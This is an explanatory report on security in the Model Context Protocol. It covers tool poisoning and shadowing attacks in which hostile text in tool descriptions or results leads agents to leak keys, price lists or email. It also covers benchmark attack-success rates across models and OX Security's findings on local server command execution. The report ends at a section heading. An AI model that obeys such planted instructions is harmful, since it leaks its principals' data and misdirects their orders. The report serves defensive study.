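# Agent tool protocols as an attack surface, and how to verify AI agents

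## How AI agents reach tools, and who has to trust whom

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool can be almost any function outside the model, such as searching a mailbox, reading a file or placing an order. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call outside tools. Because the standard is open, anyone can publish a program that offers tools over it, and one bad program can harm every agent that loads it. The services that agents call also need to find out which agent is calling, whom it acts for and what it is allowed to do.

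A language model on its own only produces text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how a model without tools suggests steps and the user carries them out, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. The model does not see what happens, so it guesses. Developers could always write code to connect a model to a particular system, but each new data source needed its own custom code. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), the AI developer Anthropic gave this as its reason for creating the protocol. With a shared standard, a company can write one connector for its product that any compatible AI application can use.

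### Host, client and tool server

The host is the AI application that runs the model, such as a chat app, a code editor or a company's own purchasing system. A tool server is a program that offers tools to the host. The host creates a separate component, called a client, for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives the example of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, which creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and another when it connects to a server for local files.

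Most of the responsibility for security lies with the host. *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, makes the host responsible for controlling connection permissions, handling user consent and gathering context for the model. The chapter also says servers should be "extremely easy to build", which is a large part of why so many exist. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, so the host gives each one only the information it needs.

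That separation limits what a server receives but does much less to limit what it sends. The host collects tool definitions and results from all its servers and puts them into the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next output. A sentence from a weather server can therefore appear a few lines away from one from the company's bank.

### One tool call, from request to result

A tool definition gives a tool's name, description and input format. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses the example of a tool named `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one required text input, a city name or zip code. A definition can also include a display title, icons, an output format and annotations, which are the server's claims about how the tool behaves. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted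 server.

Suppose a user asks about the weather in New York. The call then runs as follows:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. It also states how long the client may reuse them (five minutes, in the specification's example).
2. The host puts the definitions into the model's context together with the user's question.
3. The model picks `get_weather` and writes out a call with "New York" as the location.
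4. The host may show the call to the user, who can refuse it.
5. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the location.
6. The server runs its own code and returns a result, here a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies.
7. The host adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the user or makes another call.

If a server needs more information to finish a call, such as a username or a confirmation, it returns a request for that input. The client then repeats the original call with the answer attached.

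Text from the server enters the model's context twice in this sequence, first as a description and later as a result. The server's author writes the description in ordinary prose, and no separate channel marks it as information rather than instruction. An author who puts commands in the description is attempting tool poisoning.

Step 4 is optional. The MCP specification says there "should" always be a human able to deny a call, which in a technical standard is a recommendation rather than a requirement. It also only recommends showing the user what a call will send out and checking results before the model reads them. A host can therefore comply with MCP even if it runs every call without asking anyone.

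Approving a tool once provides limited assurance, because the list of tools may change over time. Servers that declare support for change notices are advised, but not required, to notify clients that have subscribed to them. Names don't reliably identify tools either. A tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and the names servers give themselves aren't guaranteed to be unique.

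### Local and remote servers

Some servers run on the user's machine. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client starts such a server as a program and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. Other servers run on somebody else's machines, and the client sends each message to a single web address over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The messages have the same meaning in both cases.

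Local and remote servers differ in where the code runs and who controls it. A local server is software on the user's own computer, often with the same access to files as the user's other programs. A remote server receives only what the client sends, but its operator can change it at any moment. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that a malicious operator could switch a remote server's tool descriptions at will, or on a timer, without the user doing anything. A local server distributed as a package changes only when the user installs an update, so the user has a chance to review what changed, though Schneider thinks few people do.

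Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a remote server that restricts access should use OAuth, a web login standard, while a local server should take its passwords or keys from environment settings on the machine where it runs. Authorisation is optional for both, so a server with no access control is still a valid MCP server.

### From one company's project to common infrastructure

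Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024, and its rival OpenAI adopted it four months later. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) reported that OpenAI would add support first to its toolkit for building agents, and to the ChatGPT desktop app in the following months. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Cursor also supported MCP.

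On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the Linux kernel and other open-source projects (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund. The existing maintainers stayed in charge of technical decisions. At the time, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers.

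The most recent figures were published on 28 July 2026, alongside a new revision of the standard. The maintainers' announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across the four main development kits, and more than a billion in total each for Python and TypeScript. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gave a more cautious figure of over 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the year. It also listed over 950 servers in the directory for Claude products, up from about 75 in December. Downloads are a rough measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, and the December download figure covered only two languages. Even so, growth this large is hard to explain without substantial real adoption.

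The July revision made the protocol stateless, so a server can process each message without a record of earlier ones. Previously, the client and server began with a handshake to agree on a version and features. A remote server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request. Google, which helped lead the change, says this tied each client to the machine that held its session, making it hard to spread traffic across many machines. In a before-and-after example published by the Model Context Protocol maintainers, the same search now takes one self-contained request, which any copy of the server can answer.

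Each request now includes the protocol version, the features that the client supports and usually the client's name. The client supplies that name itself, so it doesn't prove which client sent the request. Requests over HTTP also include the tool's name in a header, so a company can block particular tools at a gateway between its agents and the internet without reading the message body.

Servers that need to remember something, such as a shopping basket, now return an identifier, which the model includes in later calls. The maintainers warn that the identifier doesn't prove the caller may use that basket, so a server with a login should check permission on every call. Otherwise anyone who learned the identifier could open the basket.

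The old and new versions will coexist for some time. The maintainers have written instructions for clients that need to work with both, and have promised to wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before removing it.

MCP lets agents call tools, while a separate protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets them work with other agents. An agent using A2A publishes an agent card listing its address, skills and login requirements, which another agent can read to send it a task. In *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, Dubach advises companies to start with MCP and add A2A once work has to cross between agents or organisations. The sender sets the goal but has much less say over the steps, because the receiving agent makes its own choices. The receiving agent may also have its own tools, and it may be at a company with which the sender's operator has no contract.

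### Firm A buys from supplier B

Firm A makes furniture and runs a purchasing agent. Its purchasing manager asks the agent to buy 2,000 hinges from supplier B, delivered by the end of the month, for at most €5,000 including transport. The agent has access to two remote tool servers. A third-party company runs one, which offers shipping quotes from many carriers. Supplier B runs the other, which has tools for checking stock and placing orders.

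The purchasing agent checks the price with supplier B and compares shipping quotes. It then uses A2A to hand the delivery to a second agent, which belongs to a logistics company. The second agent books a lorry and contacts supplier B to arrange collection, while the purchasing agent places the order. Firm A is the principal, because the agents act on its behalf. It is also the operator of the purchasing agent and can stop it. The logistics company is the operator of the second agent.

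In computer security, authentication means checking who is making a request. When supplier B receives a request in the name of firm A's purchasing agent, it authenticates the request by asking for something that only that agent should be able to present.

Authorisation is deciding what the caller may do. Supplier B may be sure it is dealing with firm A's agent and still refuse an order above firm A's credit limit.

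Delegation means a principal or an agent passes some of its authority to another agent. The manager delegates the power to spend up to €5,000. The purchasing agent delegates the power to arrange a collection, but should not also delegate the power to buy more hinges.

An access token is a credential that a program sends with a request to show that the request is authorised. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so a server must accept only tokens that specify it as their destination. That way, a token for the shipping-quote server does not work at supplier B.

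OAuth is the standard for letting a program use a person's account without giving it the password. The person logs in to an authorisation server and approves the request, and the server issues the program a token. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the token as the owner's authority on loan, limited in scope and time. The owner consents once, but the agent may then make hundreds of calls that the owner never anticipated.

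A digital signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows that the key's holder signed a message and that nobody has altered the message since, but not that the message is true or that the signer is honest.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. For example, a stranger who cannot order hinges on firm A's account might get the purchasing agent to order them by putting instructions in a shipping quote.

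Tool servers can be confused deputies too. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns of servers that accept a token meant for another service and forward it unchanged. Schneider blames the protocol itself, arguing that an MCP request does not inherently identify the user behind it. That is true of servers without a login. Dissanayaka describes how, on a server that uses OAuth, the user's consent, the token and the audit log link a request to that user. Requests are therefore hardest to link to a user on servers that leave out the optional authorisation.

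Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that an MCP deployment is rarely a matter between two parties, and that each trust relation in it therefore needs to be explicit. Firm A's small purchase already contains a dozen:

| Who relies | On whom | For what |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing manager | The purchasing agent, including its host and model | Buying what the manager asked for, within the budget |
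| Firm A | The registry or website where it found the servers | Names that lead to the genuine servers |
| Firm A | The shipping-quote company | Honest tool definitions and quotes, now and after every change, and discretion about the order |
| Firm A | Supplier B | Correct stock and prices, and no hidden instructions in its tools |
| Firm A | The logistics company and its agent | Doing the delivery job and nothing beyond it |
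| The shipping-quote company | The carriers whose prices it passes on | Correct rates |
| The shipping-quote company | The purchasing agent | Evidence that a customer sent it |
| The logistics company | The purchasing agent | Evidence that firm A wants the delivery and will pay |
| Supplier B | The purchasing agent | Evidence that it acts for firm A and may place this order |
| Supplier B | The second agent | Evidence that firm A wants it to collect the goods |
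| Firm A and supplier B | The authorisation server | Issuing tokens only with firm A's consent |
| Supplier B | The shipping-quote company | Not steering the agent into an order that firm A never wanted |

The last relation is easy to overlook because supplier B has no contract with the shipping-quote company and may not know that it exists. The two servers never exchange a message, and their text is combined only in the context of firm A's model. If a quote contains hostile instructions and the model follows them, supplier B receives an order that passes every identity check, since it comes from the right agent with a valid token. An impostor can also place orders in firm A's name, even if every tool firm A loads is safe.

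So there are two questions that need separate answers: whether firm A can trust the tools its agent loads, and whether supplier B can tell which agent is calling and for whom.

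## Hostile instructions in tool descriptions and results

A tool server can harm the agents that load it even if its code does nothing wrong, because a model may follow instructions in the text that comes with a tool. *MCP Security Notification* (2025), by the agent security company Invariant Labs, named this attack tool poisoning. The company built a tool that appeared to add two numbers and loaded it into the code editor Cursor. The tool's description also contained instructions to read private files on the user's computer, pass their contents to the server in an extra input field and not mention doing so. The model sent the server a file that typically holds passwords for other tool servers and a secret key for logging in to remote machines.

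### Why a model can't separate a description from a command

A model reads its whole context, from the host's instructions to the results of earlier calls, as one long sequence of text. Hosts mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. These measures make a model less likely to follow instructions in the wrong part of the context, such as a tool result. They don't provide the kind of guarantee that ordinary software can, such as ensuring that a database never runs a customer's name as a command.

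*MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), points out that models choose tools by reading free text that the protocol does not check. Each input field of a tool can also have its own description, which the model reads.

A rule against commands in tool descriptions would flag many harmless tools, because useful descriptions often specify which tool to call first or when to use a different one. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions on 125 harmless ones from ten servers. It flagged nine, six of which only referred to another tool on the same server. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who gives it and why. An instruction to look up firm A's prices makes sense in supplier B's ordering tool, but much less sense in a tool for shipping quotes.

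### A poisoned quote server

Suppose the company behind firm A's shipping-quote server wants to find out what firm A pays its suppliers. It adds a few sentences to the definition of its quote tool, and the purchase then runs as follows:

1. The purchasing manager sees a tool for shipping quotes in the host's list, with a short summary.
2. The host puts the full definition into the model's context. The definition includes a false claim that carriers need the buyer's price list to insure the goods, and an optional field for notes.
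3. The manager asks the agent to buy the hinges. The model calls supplier B's price tool and fetches every price that firm A has negotiated, although the order needs only one.
4. The model asks for a quote and copies the price list into the notes.
5. The quote server keeps the list and returns genuine quotes. The agent orders the hinges on time and within the budget.

The purchasing agent is the confused deputy here. The tool that discloses the prices belongs to supplier B and works as it should. Supplier B has no reason to refuse the request, because firm A has a right to see its own prices.

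Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario involving much the same attack on a financial analyst's agent. The analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, and the agent gathers financial records that the question doesn't require. It then sends them to the poisoned tool in an ordinary-looking call, because the tool's description presents the records as required for fraud checks. The description was harmless when the company approved the tool, but it changed afterwards.

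### Text in results, and text about other servers' tools

The quote company put its instructions in a tool definition. The model reads tool definitions before it calls any tool, and the text stays in its context even when the task has nothing to do with shipping.

Hostile text can also arrive in a result, and the server's operator may not be at fault. One of the carriers could write instructions into the remarks beside its price, and the quote server would pass them on. Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which an agent read a hostile file in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The file led the agent to use a second tool to take data out of private repositories.

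Text from one server can also change how the model uses another server's tools, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing. In its second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about the email tool. Cursor's agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient, and the adding tool never had to run. A similar rule in firm A's quote tool could send the hinges to somebody else's warehouse. The agent would place that order through supplier B without calling the quote server.

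Firm A can inspect a tool's definition before its agent uses the tool, but it can't inspect the carriers' remarks in advance because they don't exist until the agent asks for a quote.

### Why approval prompts often miss the attack

When Invariant Labs tested Cursor, the approval dialog showed a simplified summary of the tool call. Even the expanded view hid the stolen key, so the user had no practical way to notice the theft.

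A dialog that showed every input would have exposed the key, but the purchasing manager would still have to spot one wrong line in a delivery address, or know that a quote doesn't require a price list. The dialog also shows what the agent is about to do but not which text led to it. Shaikh and Montaruli make this criticism of Agno, a framework (a code library for building agents) that can ask for confirmation before each call. Shen and colleagues also list consent fatigue as a threat. Someone who approves dozens of harmless calls a day is unlikely to read the next one closely.

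*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) ranks Claude Desktop and the coding agent Cline as the most secure of the hosts it compares, and Cursor as the most vulnerable. Stricter hosts show more warnings and ask for more confirmations, which can make them tiresome to use. Rankings like this may partly reflect the models the hosts run. In the November 2025 tests for *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), most of the seven applications ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Cursor used several models by default.

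These weaknesses matter because safety depends heavily on the dialog. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes human approval as the primary and often the only defence against harmful actions by agents. Software makers rely on it too. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that hosts should protect users by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, which makes a popular framework, said its library is supposed to pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft said its documentation treats MCP servers as trusted.

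### What the experiments found

The first large test came four months after the Cursor demonstration. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used 353 real tools from 45 public servers to create 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned tool. They ran the cases on 20 model configurations and counted an attack as successful if the model produced a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the attacker's instructions. On average, 36.5% of attacks succeeded, with a high of 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. Most of the failed attacks did not work because the model ignored the hostile text.

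Attacks that changed one input of a call the user wanted succeeded more often (46.7%) than attacks that triggered an unrelated call in the background (26.7%). Wang and colleagues think a changed input is harder for a model to detect because the call still matches the request. They also tested hostile texts that other researchers had written for tool results by moving them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. Their explanation is that a result is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many and has no effect unless it specifies when to act. A model that passes a test with one kind of text may therefore fail with the other.

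*MCPTox* recorded what models tried to do but did not check whether damage resulted. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran 32 cases in an isolated environment and then checked for changed files and outgoing data. It tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, running each case five times per model. Attack success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. Every model also completed the user's task more than 90% of the time, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Attacks that used an altered version of a familiar tool succeeded in 95.2% of runs, compared with 82.8% for a newly added tool. The researchers suggest that models trust familiar tools more, though the two groups of attacks also used different wording.

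Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, compared several attack routes in 2,579 completed runs covering email, documents and cryptocurrency. Poisoned tool definitions succeeded in 22.6% of runs, malicious servers that steered the agent towards another tool in 34.5%, and instructions hidden in images in 38.7%. In a smaller test, an image contained the attacker's address, and the agent sent its message there in all five runs. After the researchers hardened the server, the agent still processed the image and sent the message, but never to the attacker. All four models were from OpenAI's older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

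The best evidence on newer models comes from Shaikh and Montaruli, who ran 45 attacks on 18 models through 12 frameworks in July 2026. Each agent had access to an honest server with five tools, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. The researchers also set up a web server to play the attacker's part and record whatever reached it. Across all valid tests, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but the models differed enormously:

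| Model | Successful attacks | Valid tests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
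| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The secret reached the attacker's server in 12.1% of the successful attacks. In another 23.0%, the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. In the remaining 64.9%, the agent made the hostile call but nothing reached the attacker's server. Most of these calls went to dummy tools on the malicious server, which the researchers had built to log a call and send nothing, so the 64.9% figure doesn't mean that most attacks would fail in practice.

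None of the 12 frameworks inspected descriptions for hostile text, and attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time on nine of them. Two others had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI (16.6%) does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked attacks that reused the name of a legitimate tool, and AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed.

### Do stronger models resist better?

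Tests on older models suggested the opposite. When Wang and colleagues switched on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate rose from 14.0% to 41.8%. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that follows instructions more carefully will do the same with hostile ones. Some weaker models were safe only because they couldn't complete all the steps of an attack.

Newer models fit that pattern less well. Anthropic's Sonnet line improved from 14.5% to 1.9% between versions 4.5 and 5, while Mistral's large model worsened from 21.6% to 43.7%. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that a developer's investment in alignment (training a model to behave as intended) matters more than the model's size or age. This is plausible, but they could not observe how the developers trained their models.

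*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) also reports mixed results, for a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. The study compared two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five of the attacks relied on the wording of a description. The average success rate was lower against the newer models for three of these attacks and unchanged for the other two. In one of the three, however, the success rate against Claude rose from 30% to 50%.

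A model can also identify an attack and still carry it out. In four of the ten attacks that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, the model's output identified the text as a prompt injection before it made the hostile call. Liu and colleagues saw some DeepSeek and Claude models detect the damage afterwards and try to undo it. An agent may restore a deleted file this way, but it can't recover a price list already sent outside the company.

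### From the laboratory to real use

Attack success rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o followed poisoned descriptions 99.7% of the time in Liu and colleagues' experiment and 25.1% of the time in Hao and Tan's. DeepSeek-R1's rates were 90.0% in Liu and colleagues' experiment, 70.9% in *MCPTox* and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so their low figure may partly reflect a model that seldom used the tools. Firm A therefore cannot use any single percentage from these studies as an estimate of its own risk.

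The tests also start with the malicious server already loaded, though getting a victim to load it is the hardest step for many attackers. A search of the public MCP registry found no poisoned definitions, although Shen and colleagues cite community reports of poisoned descriptions in two other registries, Smithery and Glama. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the agent had permission to run any tool it chose, which a careful company would not allow.

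Other features of the tests make agents look safer than they are. Shaikh and Montaruli tested every model with the same attacks, which they derived from published techniques, and they acknowledge that some models may have been trained on similar attacks. A determined attacker would keep rewriting the text until it worked. *MCP-ITP* (2026) describes a system that automates this rewriting and achieved success rates of up to 84.2%.

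Even a 1.5% success rate is only limited reassurance. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations of model, framework and attack gave the same outcome, which suggests that success depends more on the particular text and setup than on luck. An attacker who finds one of the rare texts that work against a strong model could therefore use it repeatedly.

### Is this just prompt injection?

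There is a good case that tool poisoning is nothing new. Invariant Labs itself calls it a specialised form of indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text comes from outside material rather than from the user. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, argues that models will trust any text that sounds convincing, whatever its source. He says the danger comes from combining untrusted text with tools that can act for the user, and is especially serious when the agent can also read private data and send it out. Such an agent would be at risk from web pages or email even if it had never used MCP, so fixing tool definitions alone would leave those routes open.

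Gaire and colleagues argue that because MCP standardises how agents use tools, an attacker can repeat one successful pattern across many implementations. The attacker does not need to study how each company connects its agent to its tools, since a poisoned definition arrives in the same fields everywhere. The near-identical results from nine frameworks support this argument, but the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Amazon Nova Pro limits it, because a text that reaches every agent may still work on only some of them.

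Both sides can be right, since one describes why the attack works and the other how it reaches the model. Their disagreement matters more for remedies. Shaikh and Montaruli want MCP to label text as either description or instruction, so that hosts can treat them differently. A common label would be easy to adopt widely, but a malicious server could label its own text falsely, and even a correct label would work only if the model respected it. Willison's argument supports limiting what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text, which would also protect firm A from a hostile remark in a carrier's quote.

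## Programs started on the user's machine, and whose job it is to make that safe

Hostile text in a tool definition does harm only if a model follows it. But a local tool server is a program on the user's computer, so a hostile one can steal files without the model's involvement. Even Claude Fable 5, which followed almost none of the hostile texts in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, would offer no protection against such a server.

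### What happens when a host starts a server

A host's configuration file lists its tool servers. The entry for a local server contains a command, which names the program to run, and any options and environment settings the program needs. The security firm Cantina examined the code of the official development kits and shows how the kits pass these values to the operating system, which starts the program. The program runs with the host's rights, which are normally the same as the user's.

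Suppose firm A adds a local server that reads invoices from the purchasing manager's disk. The program can also read any other file the manager can open and send it over the internet. Cantina warns that on a developer's machine, such a program may reach source code, login keys for other machines, cloud credentials and browser sessions. The tools that the server offers to the model don't limit what the program itself can do. A server whose only tool reads invoices could copy the manager's saved passwords as soon as it starts, before the model has called the tool.

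Approval prompts don't solve this problem. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) points out that approving a server's definition does not restrict the program once it is running. Refusing a tool call stops that call but not the program. Something outside the program has to restrict it, such as a sandbox that limits which files and connections it can use.

A remote server has no such access to the user's files, but strangers may be able to reach it over the internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) therefore places a local server within the same trust boundary as the host, while a remote one needs the login checks and access controls of an ordinary web application.

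### What OX Security reported

On 15 April 2026 the security company OX Security announced what it called a critical, systemic vulnerability in MCP. The research began with GPT Researcher, an open-source research tool that lets users add local tool servers. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, the researchers found that the machine running GPT Researcher would carry out any command they entered, even if no tool server started. They first suspected a LangChain component, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP development kits.

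OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* blames a design decision shared by the kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. Anthropic and LangChain replied that this was expected behaviour. ITPro quotes Anthropic as telling OX Security that it was not "a valid security vulnerability", because the user must explicitly permit the change to the configuration file. According to OX Security, Anthropic also said that checking the input was the developer's responsibility, and declined to change the protocol.

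The finding that commands run even when no server starts is less serious than it sounds, because a client has to run a program to find out whether it will reply as a tool server. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* is right that an error message after the program has run comes too late to prevent damage. But a malicious program could also reply correctly and do the same damage, so a successful start is no evidence of safety.

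Hackaday's *How Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol Allows For Easy Remote Execution* (2026) describes the problem as a failure to clean up input before running it in a shell, a program that interprets typed commands. Cleaning up input can keep a shell from running part of a file name as a new command. However, the TypeScript code that Cantina reproduces starts the chosen program directly, with the shell switched off. Removing special characters doesn't prevent an outsider from choosing that program, which is the danger here.

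OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* supports the company's count of ten or more serious vulnerabilities. It describes flaws in 17 products, 12 of which have a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The company rates ten of those 12 as critical and two as high. The advisory also lists five related vulnerabilities that other researchers reported separately. A shorter table in the company's main post has ten entries, two of which share a CVE number. The table marks three products as patched and one as having added a warning.

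### When users configure their own machines

If firm A's purchasing manager enters a command in the host's settings and the host runs it, nobody gains new power, because the manager could have run the same program directly. A reader of Hackaday's article compared this to setting up a web server to erase its own disk, which would not make the web's protocol faulty. Penligent, a security vendor, likewise argues that a client has to start something to talk to a local server. Anthropic's answer is convincing here, as long as the user knows what the command is.

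According to a Model Context Protocol proposal on one-click installation, hosts could run a command embedded in an install link without showing it to the user. Cantina reports that the project's security guidance now requires hosts that offer one-click installation to show the exact command, mark it as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval.

An agent may also be able to edit the configuration file. In OX Security's test of the code editor Windsurf, hostile text from a website led the agent to add a local server to the file. Windsurf then ran the new server's command without asking the user. Anthropic's argument about permission fails here because the user had no chance to refuse.

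Other coding assistants that OX Security tested, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, required at least one user approval. The advisory says users could approve a change without knowing what it contained, but the vendors did not count this as a vulnerability. OX Security's main post is inconsistent about Cursor. It lists both Cursor and Windsurf as open to attacks that need no click, but later says that only Windsurf needed no user interaction.

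Makers of coding assistants can fix this without any change to MCP. Cantina describes an earlier flaw in Cursor that also let hostile text add a tool server. Cursor fixed it by stopping its agent from writing to the relevant files without approval. OX Security's summary for managers, *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, notes that Copilot showed an explicit warning.

### When a web product takes commands from strangers

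One of the 12 numbered vulnerabilities is in Windsurf. Most of the others are in web products that let people add tool servers through a settings page or a network request. The command then runs on the machine that hosts the product, which may belong to someone else. The product becomes a confused deputy, because it uses its own rights on that machine for an outsider. Anthropic's answer about user permission doesn't apply, since nobody at the company running the product has approved the command.

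How easily an outsider could do this varied. LangFlow, an open-source AI development tool owned by IBM, gave any visitor the session token needed to change its settings. Bisheng required an account, but anyone could register for one. LiteLLM also required a login, so only people with accounts could carry out the attack, but they could still do harm. If firm A's shipping-quote company ran a product like this, a customer with an ordinary account might be able to read other customers' orders.

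The settings page of Letta, a platform for building agents with memory, offered only remote tool servers, but the software behind the page still accepted local ones. The researchers altered a request and ran a command on Letta's production machines. According to the advisory, Letta has since patched its official website.

OX Security says it ran commands on six live services, which is much stronger evidence than an argument about code alone. Some other vendors rejected its reports because their products deliberately let users run code inside a sandbox. OX Security agrees that isolation can protect other users' data, but says an attacker could still use the vendor's computing power for free, for instance to mine cryptocurrency. That would do much less harm than reading a company's databases, so the same behaviour in the development kits can have very different consequences.

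### What the large numbers count

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports 150 million downloads of the MCP development kits in four languages. Downloads are a poor measure of use and an even worse measure of vulnerable machines, because developers who build remote tool servers download the same kits. At the rate Anthropic reported in December 2025, the Python and TypeScript kits alone would pass 150 million downloads in less than two months.

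The basis for the 7,000-server figure is less clear. OX Security calls the servers publicly accessible in its main post but does not explain how it identified them. A news report, *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, says the researchers scanned for servers on public internet addresses with the local connection method active. A local tool server has no internet address of its own, so the scan probably found web products that can start one. The figure does not show how many of those products would have accepted a stranger's command.

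OX Security used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 915 publicly accessible copies of LangFlow. OX Security's advisory lists every version as affected.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) searched 11 sources and confirmed 640 MCP servers reachable over the internet. This figure is lower than OX Security's but doesn't disprove it, because the study counted tool servers rather than products that start them. It also found 41.6% turnover within three days, so any such count goes out of date quickly.

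The researchers extrapolated the 200,000 figure from a smaller number. The main post gives it as an upper limit ("up to 200,000 vulnerable instances"), but the summary for managers gives it as a minimum ("200K+ exposed servers"). The six live services and 12 numbered vulnerabilities support the claim that the mistake is common, but the three large figures don't show how many machines an attacker could take over.

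### Should the development kits prevent it?

OX Security argues that most developers are not security specialists, so tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find the danger. A safeguard in the official kits would reach many products at once. The advisory supports this argument, since similar mistakes in 17 products suggest that the kits are easy to misuse.

The case for leaving the job to product developers is that they know where a command came from, whereas the development kit receives the same values whether the user typed them or a stranger sent them over the internet. Developers can let only administrators add local servers, or let nobody add them through the web.

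OX Security proposed changing the kits so that users could choose only from commands the developer had approved, or so that developers had to switch on a clearly labelled unsafe mode before their product could run arbitrary commands. It also suggested starting servers only from a manifest, a file that declares in advance what may run.

A list of permitted programs would not be enough. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, already had such a list and removed special characters from the input. OX Security got around both measures because one of the permitted programs could run other commands. Cantina recommends a stricter system, where users pick a server from an approved catalogue and the product looks up the complete command. The kits could provide the mechanism, but each company would still have to decide what belongs in its catalogue.

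An unsafe mode would be easier to add, but it would work mainly as a warning, since developers in a hurry could switch it on and keep accepting commands from strangers. Still, switching it on would be a visible choice that a reviewer or an automated code check could spot. OX Security makes a good case for this modest change. It is less convincing when it presents every product that uses the kits as vulnerable, because a product that runs only commands its developer set in advance doesn't let outsiders supply their own.

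The MCP maintainers knew that the local connection method, STDIO, could run any program on the user's machine. Cantina quotes their meeting notes from 31 March 2026, two weeks before OX Security's announcement: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers, but still held developers responsible for securing the code.

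Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says the kits do not protect either side of a local connection from the other, and that the connection "is not a sandbox". This makes the division of responsibility clear to developers who read it. But OX Security found that the kits gave no warning when a program passed them a user's command, so developers who haven't read the policy may still build that mistake into a product.

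### When a remote server attacks the client

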